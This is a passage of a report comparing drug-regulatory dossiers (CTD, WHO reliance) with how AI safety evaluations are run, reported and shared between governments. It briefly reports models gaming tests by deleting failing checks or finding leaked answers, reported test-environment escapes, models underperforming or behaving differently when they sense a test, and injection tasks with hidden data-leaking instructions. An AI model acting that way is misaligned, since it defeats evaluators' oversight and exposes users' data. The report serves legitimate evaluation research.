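Scores also rise with the budget an evaluator allows, which is often a cap on tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The Network cites a British study of hacking tasks in which bigger budgets produced higher success rates. For example, a model might need under a million tokens for each of 40 exercises out of 100, and between one and ten million for each of another 25. An evaluator who stops at one million would report 40% and one who stops at ten million would report 65%, but neither would know how the model would score with a hundred million.

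### What the joint tests found

The Network's members have studied test set-up together in three published exercises. In the first, a pilot in November 2024, the Network (then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes) ran a model on both Moonshot and Inspect, and its members discussed how their differences in method affected the results. The second, reported in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), compared safeguards in languages including Cantonese and Telugu.

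The third exercise, on agents, is the most relevant to dangerous capabilities. Its main purpose, according to *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), was to understand problems of method more than to rank models. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 158 tasks, eight languages besides English, two models as agents and two more as judges. The testers had to alter many of the tasks. Some came from chatbot tests, so the testers changed requests like "how can I do this" to "do this for me". In some existing tests, a language model simulated tools such as an email program, and its replies changed from run to run. The testers replaced it with fixed, hand-written tools so that the agents would face the same conditions in every language.

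They also had to decide what counted as safe. In some tasks, the agent was given a harmless job, such as reading a file, but the file contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. The agent passed if it ignored the instruction but failed if it refused the whole job, even though no data leaked. If an agent ignored the hidden instruction in 75 of 100 such tasks, refused the job in 15 and obeyed the instruction in 10, its pass rate under the exercise's rule would be 75%. An institute that counted refusals as safe would report 90% from the same logs. The diabetes trial raised the same problem, which the addendum to E9 addresses.

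A single AI judge marked the answers in the multilingual exercise. In a later exercise, the testers used two judges and counted how often each disagreed with the human markers. They chose one judge whose developer promised support only for English, which let them examine how much a judge's languages matter. The British-led part of the later exercise, on hacking, includes separate analyses of prompt variations and of bugs in the virtual machines that ran the tests.

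For the fraud and leakage tasks, Singapore ran the main tests, France and South Korea ran variations, and the other participants mostly translated tasks, marked answers and analysed results. The exercise could therefore reveal disagreements about marking, but it was not designed to test whether nine institutes working separately would get the same score. Chemists check for that kind of agreement by sending samples of one material to several laboratories. The hacking tests came closer to such a check because three members ran them, as reported in the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied all three exercises and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. Kenya went from marking answers to designing tasks, but they found no record of it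 running a model. The United States is not among the participants listed for the second or third exercise.

### Why a fixed test wears out

Publishing an AI test can change its results, because the questions and answers may end up in the text that developers use to train the next model. Evaluators call this contamination. If a model can answer 60% of such questions without having seen them, but has memorised leaked answers to 40 of the 100 questions on a test, it will score 76%. Q1 did not create this problem for drug testing, because publishing it did not change how tablets age.

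The Canadian institute advises evaluators to keep some questions private and compare the two scores. In this case the private questions would give about 60%, and the gap would expose the problem. A small private set may not be enough, because developers can use the public questions to generate thousands of similar ones for training. The institute therefore thinks only withholding a large proportion would reduce the risk substantially. Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reports that NIST began a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data nobody outside has seen. It will start with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Secrecy makes it harder for foreign reviewers to rely on the results, though, because they cannot read the questions to judge their quality.

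Models also cheat by reaching a high score without doing the task. The Network lists models that looked up a benchmark's answers online, deleted the checks their code was failing, or found a solution file left in the test environment. Evaluators can cut off internet access where the task does not need it, isolate the test computer and scan the transcripts for suspicious behaviour. But isolation can fail. PYMNTS mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Closing a loophole also changes the test, so scores from before and after are not strictly comparable.

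Awareness of being tested is harder to deal with. A model may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests an evaluation, and a standard prompt that thousands of people have posted online is probably one of the easier cues to recognise. During a test, the model might refuse a dangerous request that it would grant in ordinary use, or perform below its ability. Some models write in their reasoning that they think they are being tested, and the Network wants evaluators to report this. But a model may also respond to such cues without mentioning them, and researchers have not yet agreed how to measure this.

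### Fixed protocols or tailored ones

The European Union has set general requirements for AI evaluations without prescribing a method. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary code that developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires developers' evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

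Internal validity means the result is true of the test itself. A score of 83% is not internally valid if the marker was faulty or the model found the answers online. External validity means the result carries over to conditions outside the test. Reproducibility means another team with the same model, code and settings would get consistent results. External validity and reproducibility can conflict. A test with one attempt, a standard prompt and no tools is easy to reproduce, but it may be a poor guide to what a patient attacker could do. The appendix also requires developers to match the effort realistic misusers would put into drawing out a model's abilities, which favours tailoring the test.

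A fixed protocol lets a relying authority, such as a tax office choosing between two models, compare their scores directly. A reviewer in another country can tell what the evaluator did without reading through pages of settings. The test is also inexpensive to repeat, and a developer has less opportunity to try many set-ups and publish only the most favourable result.

But as the Network points out, testing a model with a prompt that works badly on it reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. Someone who wants to misuse a model will try prompts other than the standard one. The Canadian institute adds that overly rigid methods could encourage developers to game the test. NIST (2026) also moved towards flexibility in August with TEVV-Athlon, a framework that evaluators can adapt to each application.

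Tailoring makes the score depend on the evaluator as well as the model. A team that spends three weeks on elicitation will usually get more out of a model than a team that spends an afternoon. This makes low scores, which a government would rely on if it wanted to treat a model as safe, harder to trust than high ones. If an institute in London gets a model to break into a well-defended test network, and the logs show that it did not cheat, the model can do it, and a ministry in Lusaka does not need to know how the institute found the right prompt. If the model fails, the ministry has to ask how hard the institute tried.

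Tailoring therefore seems better for testing dangerous capabilities, because underestimating a model is usually the worse mistake. A fixed protocol is often good enough for choosing between products. An institute can also do both and report the standard score next to the best one it could get. In the hacking example, a reader would see 30% and 83% together, with the number of attempts beside each.

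A common method could also standardize the effort spent on elicitation instead of the prompt. It might require at least 80 hours of skilled work and ten million tokens per exercise, and leave the prompt's wording to the evaluator. The Network already wants every model marked the same way and wants evaluators to record every setting they tried, but it has not set a minimum for elicitation effort.

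## The Common Technical Document and what it makes comparable

A foreign reviewer also has to be able to find the results in an application. In the 1990s, a drug company that had run one set of studies for three markets still had to write them up three ways. Japan required a summary called the GAIYO, Europe required expert reports and summary tables, and FDA had its own guidance on the format of applications. ICH agreed on a single format, the Common Technical Document (CTD), in November 2000. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline M4 (R4) on common technical document (CTD)* (2021) even covers the margins, so that pages print on both European and American paper.

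The CTD became mandatory for new medicines in the EU and Japan in July 2003, according to EUPATI's *Format of the Submission*, part of a training course for patients. The FDA strongly recommended it, Canada and Switzerland accepted it, and many other countries have since followed.

### Five modules

The CTD divides a dossier into five modules. Module 1 differs from country to country, and ICH does not count it as part of the common document. A company can send the other four, without rearranging them, to any regulator that accepts the format. The last column of the table shows what a relying authority normally gets for a new medicine under WHO's collaborative procedure, according to WHO's *Proposed documentation for collaborative procedure for reference SRA-approved pharmaceutical products and vaccines* (2018).

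| Module | What it holds | What the relying authority gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Regional information | Application forms, the proposed label and whatever else the country asks for | An adapted version, with the foreign approval, assessment report and GMP documents |
| 2. Summaries | The company's overviews and summaries of Modules 3 to 5 | All of it |
| 3. Quality | Ingredients, manufacture, specifications and stability data | Nearly all of it |
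| 4. Nonclinical study reports | Full reports of laboratory and animal studies | Nothing, unless it asks |
| 5. Clinical study reports | Full reports of studies in people | Nothing, unless it asks |

The headings have fixed numbers. A tablet's stability results go in section 3.2.P.8.3, where 3 is the quality module, P is the finished product (S is the active ingredient) and 8 is stability. If European reviewers question a result from month nine, a reviewer in Lusaka can find it in the same section of her own copy of the dossier.

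Reviewers can use Module 2 to find their way into the other modules. Suppose a drug damaged the livers of dogs at high doses. The company discusses what this means for patients in the Nonclinical Overview, which should be no longer than about 30 pages. It has to cite a table and a study number next to the claim. The table, also in Module 2, summarises the doses and findings, and the study number leads to the full report in Module 4.

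The order of the studies is fixed too. Under ICH's *The Common Technical Document for the Registration of Pharmaceuticals for Human Use* (2000), the guideline on the nonclinical part, companies list toxicity studies by species, starting with mice and rats, with dogs after rabbits. Within each species, they order them by route of administration and then by duration, shortest first. A reviewer looking for a nine-month study in dogs knows where it should be and will soon see if it is missing.

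Studies in people have an extra step. The Clinical Overview, again about 30 pages, contains the company's interpretation. The Clinical Summary gives the facts in more detail, with a synopsis of each trial. Module 5 has the full trial reports and listings of individual patients. A reviewer who reads in the overview that 60% of patients in the earlier diabetes trial reached their target could use these listings to find the 100 who also took a second drug.

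The overviews are partly advocacy. Under ICH's *Revision of M4E Guideline on Enhancing the Format and Structure* (2016), a company must describe the limitations of its trials and unresolved problems, but also explain why those problems should not prevent approval. ICH's guideline for the quality section, *The Common Technical Document* (2000), sets tighter rules for the quality summary, which may not include data or justification missing from the rest of the dossier. The summary should also justify departures from guidelines, so a company that tested two batches for stability instead of three should explain why near the front of the dossier.

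### The format in WHO's procedure

WHO uses the CTD in its collaborative procedure so that companies can reuse the files they prepared for the reference authority. The procedure leaves out Modules 4 and 5 to keep the volume manageable, and because companies are more willing to take part if they share fewer commercial secrets.

A reviewer in a relying authority can therefore trace a finding from the overview to the table, but usually does not have the study report itself. If the liver damage in dogs worries her, she can ask for the report by its number, and the company has committed to supplying it. Without those citations, she would have to ask for every report or guess which study mattered.

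Applications for generic medicines are different because most of the clinical case is a bioequivalence study, which shows that the copy produces about the same levels of drug in the blood as the original. The company therefore has to send the full documentation of that study from the start.

Module 3 often leaves out part of how the active ingredient is made, because many companies buy the ingredient from a supplier that keeps some of its process secret, even from customers. The supplier's file has an open part for the customer and a closed part for the regulator. A relying authority normally gets only the open part, so it depends on the reference authority having reviewed the closed part properly.

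If the company lacks stability results for a hot climate, WHO asks it for any early data, the protocol for the missing study and a commitment to carry it out. The reviewer can see in section 3.2.P.8 that the results are missing, but she still has to decide whether to approve the medicine without them.

### Shared words and shared fields

A reviewer can find the right table and still misread it if two companies use different words for the same thing. This is a particular problem with adverse events, the medical problems patients have during a trial, whether or not the drug caused them. Suppose doctors in a trial of 1,000 people record "nausea" for 30 patients, "sick to the stomach" for 15 and "feeling queasy" for 10. Someone who counted each phrase separately would find three fairly rare events, at 3%, 1.5% and 1%.

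MedDRA, the medical dictionary that ICH developed, solves this by coding. A coder matches each phrase to the closest of tens of thousands of entries, and the dictionary links each entry to a "preferred term". All three phrases lead to the preferred term "nausea", which now has a rate of 5.5%. Preferred terms belong to broader groups, and nausea is under gastrointestinal disorders. A reviewer can therefore compare the 5.5% with the rate for another company's drug, or count all stomach and bowel problems together. GMP Publishing reports that over 9,000 organisations in 141 countries use MedDRA, and its *ICH Assembly Meeting 2025* puts the number of MedDRA languages at 27.

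Coding still requires judgement. "Depression" and "depressed mood" are separate preferred terms, and a coder may have to choose between them from a few scribbled words. If a trial has 12 patients under the first and 9 under the second, a reviewer who looks up only "depression" will find a rate of 1.2% instead of 2.1%. MedDRA has lists of related terms for such searches, but the reviewer has to know to use them. And if a doctor never asked about a patient's mood, there may be nothing to code.

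ICH has more recently standardised the trial protocol, the plan a company writes before it enrols anyone. *ICH announces new topics, adopts harmonized template for clinical trial protocols* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that its template, M11, was ready in November 2025. The template has fixed headings, some standard wording and blanks to fill in. A technical specification defines the fields so that one organisation's software can read another's protocol.

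M11 has a place for the estimand, so in the diabetes trial a reviewer could look there to see whether patients who needed a second drug counted as successes. The company still makes that choice. M11 will take years to have much effect on dossiers, because most of the trials in next year's applications began before it existed.

### From paper to data

ICH designed the CTD when companies still delivered dossiers on paper. In September 2002 it revised the numbering and headings for an electronic version, the eCTD, in which each document is a file and an index places the files under the right headings. When something changes, the company replaces only the affected file. Companies are therefore supposed to decide at the outset how finely to divide the material and keep to that division for the life of the dossier.

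RAPS's *Fundamentals of Pharmaceutical and Biologics Regulations* lists ten countries and the EU as accepting the eCTD, and often requiring it, by early 2025. In 2016 ICH added tables and appendices to the CTD guideline that show how to divide documents and where to place them in the fourth version of the eCTD. Regulators are still introducing that version. Swissmedic, the Swiss regulator, published a new edition of its instructions on 9 November 2026, according to its *General communications*.

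The files are still mostly documents for people to read. Katie Duncan, a former FDA reviewer of quality data who now works for the drug company GSK, describes the consequences in O'Connell's *ICH M4Q(R2) And M16 Modernize The CTD For Digital Submissions* (2026). She spent much of her reviewing time finding data in the dossier and copying it into her own report. Many of the questions she and her colleagues sent to companies arose because they could not find something or two sections were inconsistent. Duncan is one former reviewer, and she is arguing for a new format, but her account suggests that fixed headings help less than one might expect, even at a regulator with a large staff and long experience of using them.

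ICH is working on two remedies. The first, M4Q(R2), reorganises the quality parts of the CTD, which are Module 3 and its summary in Module 2. The current version dates from 2002, before most of ICH's modern quality guidelines were written and before antibody-drug conjugates (antibodies that carry a toxic drug to a tumour) became common. The second, M16, is a data standard for the same material. Each stability result would be labelled with its batch, month and storage condition, so a reviewer's software could put it straight into a table.

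Neither is finished. ICH published the draft of M4Q(R2) in May 2025, according to RAPS's *Industry clamors for clearer guidance*. A February 2026 news item, *ICH M4Q(R2)*, reported that the published comments ran to 145 pages. Duncan still described the guideline as work in progress in late September.

The change could make reliance harder for a while. If the EU adopted the new structure two years before Zambia, the company would have to convert its European files back to the old structure before sending them to Lusaka, and any section numbers in the European assessment report would no longer match the reviewer's copy. RQA's *ICH Expert Working Groups issue updated technical documents for three guidelines* (2026) reports that ICH issued a document in January 2026 showing how the old and new sections correspond, which should help. PhRMA, the American drug industry's trade association, wants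 regulators everywhere to switch at the same time, according to RAPS's *Industry calls for synchronized implementation of ICH M4Q(R2)* (2026). PhRMA is concerned about the cost to companies of maintaining two dossiers, but relying authorities would also benefit from a simultaneous switch.

### What a common format does not settle

The CTD does not tell a company which studies to do. ICH states this in the guideline, and for quality data the European Medicines Agency's *ICH M4Q* refers companies to other ICH and regional guidelines. A dossier with three batches and twelve months of stability data has the same headings as one with a single batch and three months. The format makes the weaker dossier easier to recognise, provided the reviewer knows from Q1 what to expect.

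Countries also still require different information. Even Module 3, one of the four common modules, includes a section for regional information. Authorities in WHO's procedure may add national requirements, although WHO encourages them to keep these to a minimum and publish them. Participating countries also have different processes for changes after approval. A company that alters how it manufactures a product has to submit the change through each country's process, and the approved versions may differ between countries for a time.

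Some countries do not use the CTD's five modules. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has its own four-part format, the ACTD. The first part covers administrative matters, and the others cover quality, nonclinical studies and clinical studies. The ACTD has no equivalent of Module 2 because each part begins with its own overview and summary. The reviewer in Jakarta from the earlier examples would therefore normally get a rearranged version of the European dossier.

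The two formats differ less than they appear to. The clinical part of the ASEAN format, as published by Singapore's regulator, HSA, repeats ICH's instructions for the Clinical Overview almost word for word, including the 30-page length. A company mostly has to move and renumber documents, which takes time and can introduce mistakes but does not require new studies. For an application in Jakarta, the missing year of stability data at 30°C and 75% humidity is a much bigger obstacle than the missing Module 2.

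### The report that ICH did not standardise

A relying authority often depends more on the reference authority's assessment report than on the company's dossier. The report matters even more when the relying authority has only the company's summaries of the animal and human studies, because the reference authority's reviewers could check those summaries against the full reports.

ICH has no common format for assessment reports. WHO's guidelines on good review practices call for thorough, well-documented reports but do not impose a template. The EU comes closest to a common format across borders, because reviewers from different member states use EMA's templates for medicines that go through the agency. A report by Dutch reviewers therefore has much the same headings as one by Swedish reviewers.

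Reports from different reference authorities still have a lot in common, partly because reviewers work through the same dossier. They usually cover quality, then animal studies, then trials, and end with the balance of benefits and risks. But EMA sums up the main effects in a table with numbers and uncertainties, while FDA uses a table with its evidence and conclusions on the disease, existing treatments, benefits and risks. FDA may also publish separate reviews by its chemists, physicians and statisticians, so a foreign reader has to piece the reasoning together. Japan's regulator writes its reports in Japanese and translates some of them.

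Reports with similar headings can also differ in how much the agency checked. FDA statisticians routinely rerun a company's analyses using individual patient data, whereas European reviewers have usually worked from the company's own analyses. Reports from both agencies might give the same 60% success rate under an efficacy heading, and a reader who does not know how each agency works could not tell from the heading that only the FDA had recalculated it.

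How much of the report a relying authority sees also varies. The reference authority and the company can agree to mask highly confidential passages, but they must indicate what kind of material is missing and how much. WHO's 2018 documents are inconsistent about whether this matters. According to the main text of the procedure, public reports normally contain too little detail for a decision. But according to its appendix of required documents, public reports are preferred because they leave out only information of competitive value. The appendix may be right about clinical trials, which involve fewer trade secrets. In manufacturing, though, the details that would help a competitor are often the ones a quality reviewer needs. The reviewer can find many of them in Module 3, but not the European reviewers' assessment of them.

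WHO has a common form, the quality information summary, for part of what the reference authority vouches for. The company fills it in and the reference authority endorses it. It covers the facts that identify the product and replaces each country's own application form. WHO has no matching form for reviewers' reasoning about whether the medicine works and is safe enough, even though it advises relying authorities to adopt the reviewers' conclusions on those questions.

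## What AI evaluation reports contain and what a common format would need

A medicine comes with two main documents, the company's dossier and the regulator's assessment report, but an AI model often comes with only one. A developer releasing a powerful model usually publishes a model report (or "system card") that describes its safety tests, gives the results and explains why the developer thinks the release is acceptable. The developer therefore acts as both applicant and reviewer. AI has no equivalent of the CTD, so readers have to learn the layout of each company's report separately.

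### The formats on offer

The most demanding format is the EU's. Developers that sign its Code of Practice prepare a Safety and Security Model Report for each of their most advanced models. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer reports every evaluation result that matters for understanding the model's large-scale risks, and describes the tasks, scoring and elicitation. Where people have taken the same test, the developer compares their scores with the model's. The report also includes at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, to limit selective reporting.

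The developer then explains why it finds the risks of releasing the model acceptable, how much safety margin it left and which foreseeable events would undermine this reasoning. It attaches any reports by outside evaluators, where confidentiality allows. It updates its report if the reasoning weakens and, with a few exceptions, every six months for its most capable models.

The full report goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, normally by the day the model goes on the market. The developer may redact only what national security laws require. The public gets only a summary, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The developer can leave out trade secrets and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

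Signing the Code is voluntary, but complying with the AI Act is mandatory. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act, while other companies have to prove compliance some other way. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The experts who chaired the drafting expected the safety chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The Act also requires "standardised protocols" for evaluations but gives developers little guidance on what those are, as El Filali and Bedar point out in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026).

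The other formats are not binding. The Canadian institute's post on the ISED website lists what any evaluator should report for any kind of test: the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results (including statistical uncertainty), and any conflicts of interest. The post also refers readers to a report template from the American institute. Reporting is one of the three parts of NIST's draft guidance on automated tests, released in January.

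*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is narrower and much more detailed. It sets out 28 criteria for how developers should report benchmark tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. The team consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. Some criteria are unusual. For example, a developer should state how long its staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether there were notable disagreements about what the results meant.

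STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting. A developer could run a poor test, describe it perfectly and meet every criterion.

| Field | EU Model Report | Canadian list | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The risks the developer identified, and how | The question behind the test, and the uses it applies to | The threat the test is relevant to |
| Model | Versions on the market and how they differ | Version and settings | Exact version, and which safeguards were on |
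| Examples | Five random inputs and outputs | A description of the data, with invented examples if necessary | One question and answer |
| Elicitation | How the developer drew out the model's abilities | Prompts and settings | Techniques, in detail |
| Uncertainty | Not a separate item | Confidence intervals | A measure of uncertainty and the number of runs |
| Comparison | Human scores, where applicable | Other models' scores | Human scores, or a reason for having none |
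| What would change the conclusion | Conditions that would undermine the case for release | Not listed | Results that would have led to a different conclusion |
| Independence | Evaluators' access and resources, and the reasons for choosing an outside evaluator | Conflicts of interest | Not listed |

In *Evaluation Cards* (June 2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues argue that forms and checklists have not caught on because they make evaluators write the same things twice. Their software instead gathers test results that are already public, puts them in a single format and flags what is missing.

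It also traces each score to its source, because the same benchmark name can cover several different tests. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on the mathematics benchmark MATH actually refers to one section of a version called MATH-500, as reported by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. An official can choose a plain-language summary, with warnings such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The cards do not grade or rank developers.

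### What published reports leave out

Reuel and colleagues ran their software on about 102,000 results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They checked whether the public record had the minimum information needed to rerun each test. For an ordinary test, this meant just two settings, the temperature and the maximum number of tokens. For tests of agents, they also looked for the evaluation plan and limits.

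Among some 50,000 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a scoring rule, 96.5% lacked at least one of these items. None of the agent tests had a plan or limits on record. The median benchmark had documentation for only about three of the fields in a 28-field list, or 10.7% of the information.

Both the developer and an outside evaluator had published results for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. The outside evaluators reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average, while the developers reported none.

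These figures probably make reporting look worse than it is. The software draws on databases and leaderboards, so it may miss a setting that a developer mentions only deep in a system card. The developers' score of exactly zero suggests that this happens. But a foreign official is also unlikely to search every system card thoroughly enough to find such settings.

For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers had nothing to check it against. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported results on the same measure, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5%. Some of these differences are due to chance, which the 5% threshold doesn't account for. If a model has an 83% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, two runs will differ by more than five points about 30% of the time. Differences in set-up probably explain much of the rest,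 but nobody can tell which ones unless the reports give the settings.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) did a smaller audit, but read the reports themselves. They compared the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM criteria. These three reports were among the most detailed available at the time. Two of the three auditors scored most of the tests separately, then all three discussed the disagreements. They also sent their findings to the companies for comment.

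OpenAI met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria at least partly for one of its tests, and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. The companies omitted different information. For a virology test that appears in all three reports, only Google gave confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores.

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more of the three companies, so any of the three could have met more than two-thirds of the criteria at least partly by copying its rivals' best work. No company met the other seven. No report included a sample question, a full account of the elicitation or a concrete statement of what results would have changed the conclusion. The lack of a full account of the elicitation is the most serious gap for a relying authority, because low scores are hard to trust without one.

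All three auditors had helped write STREAM, and they looked at only three reports, which are now about a year and a half old. It seemed to them that reporting had become more detailed over time, so newer reports may do better.

### One test, field by field

The virology test in the three reports comes from SecureBio, an independent evaluator that specialises in biological risks. The model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. Somebody trying to grow a dangerous virus would probably need the same kind of help. The table, based on the audit by Reed and colleagues, shows how a minimum set of fields would look for OpenAI's April 2025 report on o3.

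| Field | What the report gave | What a foreign reviewer could not learn |
|---|---|---|
| What the test measures | Troubleshooting of laboratory procedures in virology | What a question looks like, as there was no example |
| Answer format | One correct choice per question | Whether this was an easy or a hard way to run the test |
| Elicitation | Less than a full account | Whether more effort would have raised the score |
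| Score | 59% for o3 and 59% for the older model o1 | Whether the models were equally good or the test could not separate them |
| Uncertainty | No labelled confidence interval | How much of the score was luck |
| Human comparison | Human scores | Little, if the people took the same form of the test |
| What would change the conclusion | No concrete statement | How close 59% was to a worrying result |

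SecureBio later ran o1 and o3 on a harder form of the virology test, in which they had to pick every correct answer instead of just one. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues think the easier form may have reached its ceiling, the point at which better models stop getting higher scores. A reviewer in Lusaka who saw only the easier form's results would reasonably conclude that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

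The answer format has a large effect on scores. Suppose each question has five statements. If exactly one is correct, a guesser will score 20% on average. If any number could be correct and all five must be marked properly, a guesser will average 1 in 32, or about 3%. Under the second format, a model that judges each statement correctly 80% of the time would get 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the questions right.

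OpenAI reported which format it had used, but that wouldn't have helped the reviewer much, because she had no reason to think the format mattered. OpenAI also couldn't have warned her that it was departing from SecureBio's recommended method, because SecureBio published the recommendation only after the report came out. OpenAI clearly explained how it had changed a different test from multiple choice to open-ended questions.

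The reviewer would have had a different problem with one test in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. It consisted of 33 private questions about biological weapons, including specific steps in making them. She could not have told from the report whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure, or how detailed its answers had to be. She could have learned a good deal from one redacted question printed in the report. Even if developers trained a model on that question, its score on the test could change by only three percentage points.

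The number of questions is useful even to a reader who knows no biology. If a model answered 25 of 33 questions correctly, it would score 76%, with a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 87%. The reader could see that the test was too small to distinguish between two models with similar scores.

### Are contents easier to agree on than methods?

Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance*, argues that governments can start by agreeing on what an AI evaluation report must contain, and can use one another's results before they agree on how to test models. His list includes the model version, the evaluator's credentials and access to the model, the elicitation methods, the statistics, the hazards covered and the known limitations. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then use a report written for the EU to decide whether the evaluation was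 good enough for its own purposes. Companies would save money because they could prepare one package instead of five.

Christoph is probably right that a common format is easier to achieve than a common method. The formats above come from different groups with different aims, but they cover many of the same things. An institute can fill in a field for the number of attempts whether it makes one or fifty, but a common method would force some institutes to change what they do. Using several methods can also reveal risks that a single one would miss, and a common format still allows institutes to use different methods.

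Progress has still been slow. Christoph wanted the AI Office to publish a reporting template before August 2026 and the Network to agree on minimum contents by its next directors' meeting. The best-practice document that the Network completed in July has no section on reporting. The Canadian post predicts that templates will become more common but says they should stay flexible.

It is less clear how much a common format would help a reader who cannot judge the test. Medicines regulators had some shared methods before they had a shared format, so the reviewer in Jakarta knows how many batches to expect in a stability study. If she reads that an evaluator spent 40 hours on elicitation, she has no standard figure to compare it with.

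Some fields would help her anyway. She doesn't need to understand virology to check whether the institute tested the version her government wants to buy, with the same safeguards. She can also see whether the evaluator works for the developer, and ask why a field is empty.

A good comparison can help even more. Google's report showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro did somewhat better than earlier Gemini models on all six of its chemical and biological tests. A reader could tell that the models were improving, but not whether they were good. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. A reader with no knowledge of the tests would probably find this comparison much more worrying.

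But such a reader would miss that the experts took a harder form of the virology test than the model did, which makes the model look better by comparison. Reed and colleagues point this out in a note under their chart. One STREAM criterion is that developers should describe how the human test differed from the model's. Even with that description, the reader needs some idea of how much the difference matters.

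A common format might eventually help produce the missing standards of comparison. If 30 institutes reported the hours they spent on elicitation in the same field, a reviewer could see, for example, that most spent between 50 and 100 hours and one spent four. The reviewer still wouldn't know whether 50 hours was enough, but would know which report to question. This would work best if the fields held numbers or fixed categories that software could compare, not only descriptive paragraphs.

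A format can also mislead readers who can't judge the test. An inexperienced official may find a weak evaluation with every field filled in more persuasive than a strong one with gaps. McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM does not measure the quality of the test, but an official who sees only a high STREAM score might not know that.

Christoph's examples, Tokyo and Canberra, are the capitals of countries in the Network whose governments have specialists who could judge an unfamiliar test, while a ministry in Lusaka may have none. For a medicine, that ministry would also have the reference authority's assessment report. The EU Code specifies what developers must tell the AI Office, but it does not commit the office to write a review that other governments could read. For countries without their own evaluators, a common format for such reviews would probably be more useful than a better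 format for developers' reports. The review format would need a place for the reviewer's opinion of the test, including what the test cannot show.

Reports by independent evaluators fill part of this gap. SecureBio has tested several models before release and published reports separately from the developers, for instance on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But an outside group that runs its own tests does not necessarily review everything the developer did.

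### What evaluators hold back

No format can require evaluators to publish everything. A test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon may include correct instructions for making it, so that markers can recognise a right answer. If testers find a way past a model's safeguards, anyone who reads their exact method can use it. Publishing the questions also risks contamination, in which models are trained on the questions used to test them.

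The Canadian institute suggests that an evaluator can describe how it wrote and checked hazardous questions instead of publishing them, and perhaps make up some harmless examples. The evaluator can also describe an attack on a model's safeguards in general terms, and keep some of an ordinary test's questions private.

Evaluators can also give different readers different amounts of detail. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include the leading AI developers, has suggested three reporting tiers for biological safety tests. The table lists the main items from its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025).

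| Tier | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Public | Models tested, examples of tasks, method of analysis, main findings, results on public benchmarks, limitations |
| Trusted networks | Full descriptions of the threats, detailed methods, detailed analysis and interpretation, a general account of any enhancements to the model |
| Private | Specific weaknesses of the model, training data, private datasets |

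Suppose an institute spends 60 hours trying to get a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, and one technique works in 12 of 50 attempts. The public report could give the hours, the testers' skills and the 24% success rate. Other institutes could learn what kind of technique it was and try it on other models. The developer would get the exact wording, because it has to fix the problem. The Canadian institute's tiers work similarly, with separate levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer.

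The Frontier Model Forum adds that the right tier for some items, including the main findings, may depend on the results. Choosing the tier by result makes sense for security but could mislead the public. If an institute tests ten models and moves the three alarming results to a restricted tier, an outside reader will see only the seven reassuring ones. The institute could reduce the problem by publishing a list of every test it has run, even when it withholds the result. WHO's procedure has a comparable rule for masked passages in assessment reports.

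McCaslin and colleagues suggest another way to handle sensitive details. The developer would give them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and print that party's statement in its report. For example, the developer might withhold its elicitation methods, and the institute might confirm that they followed good practice. Medicines regulation has a similar arrangement, in which a supplier shows the closed part of its file only to the reference authority. In both cases, the relying authority has to trust someone else's reading. It would learn very little from a statement that the institute "reviewed the methods", so the institute should say which documents it read, whether it reran anything and what it was not allowed to see.

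The tiers also determine which governments can rely on a report. The detailed methods and the interpretation, which a relying authority needs most, are in the tier for trusted networks. Governments outside those networks don't receive them, and Kenya is the only African member of the Network for AI evaluation. WHO's procedure avoids this problem by giving participating countries the full assessment reports. The EU could in principle do something similar with its own information about models, because Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements.

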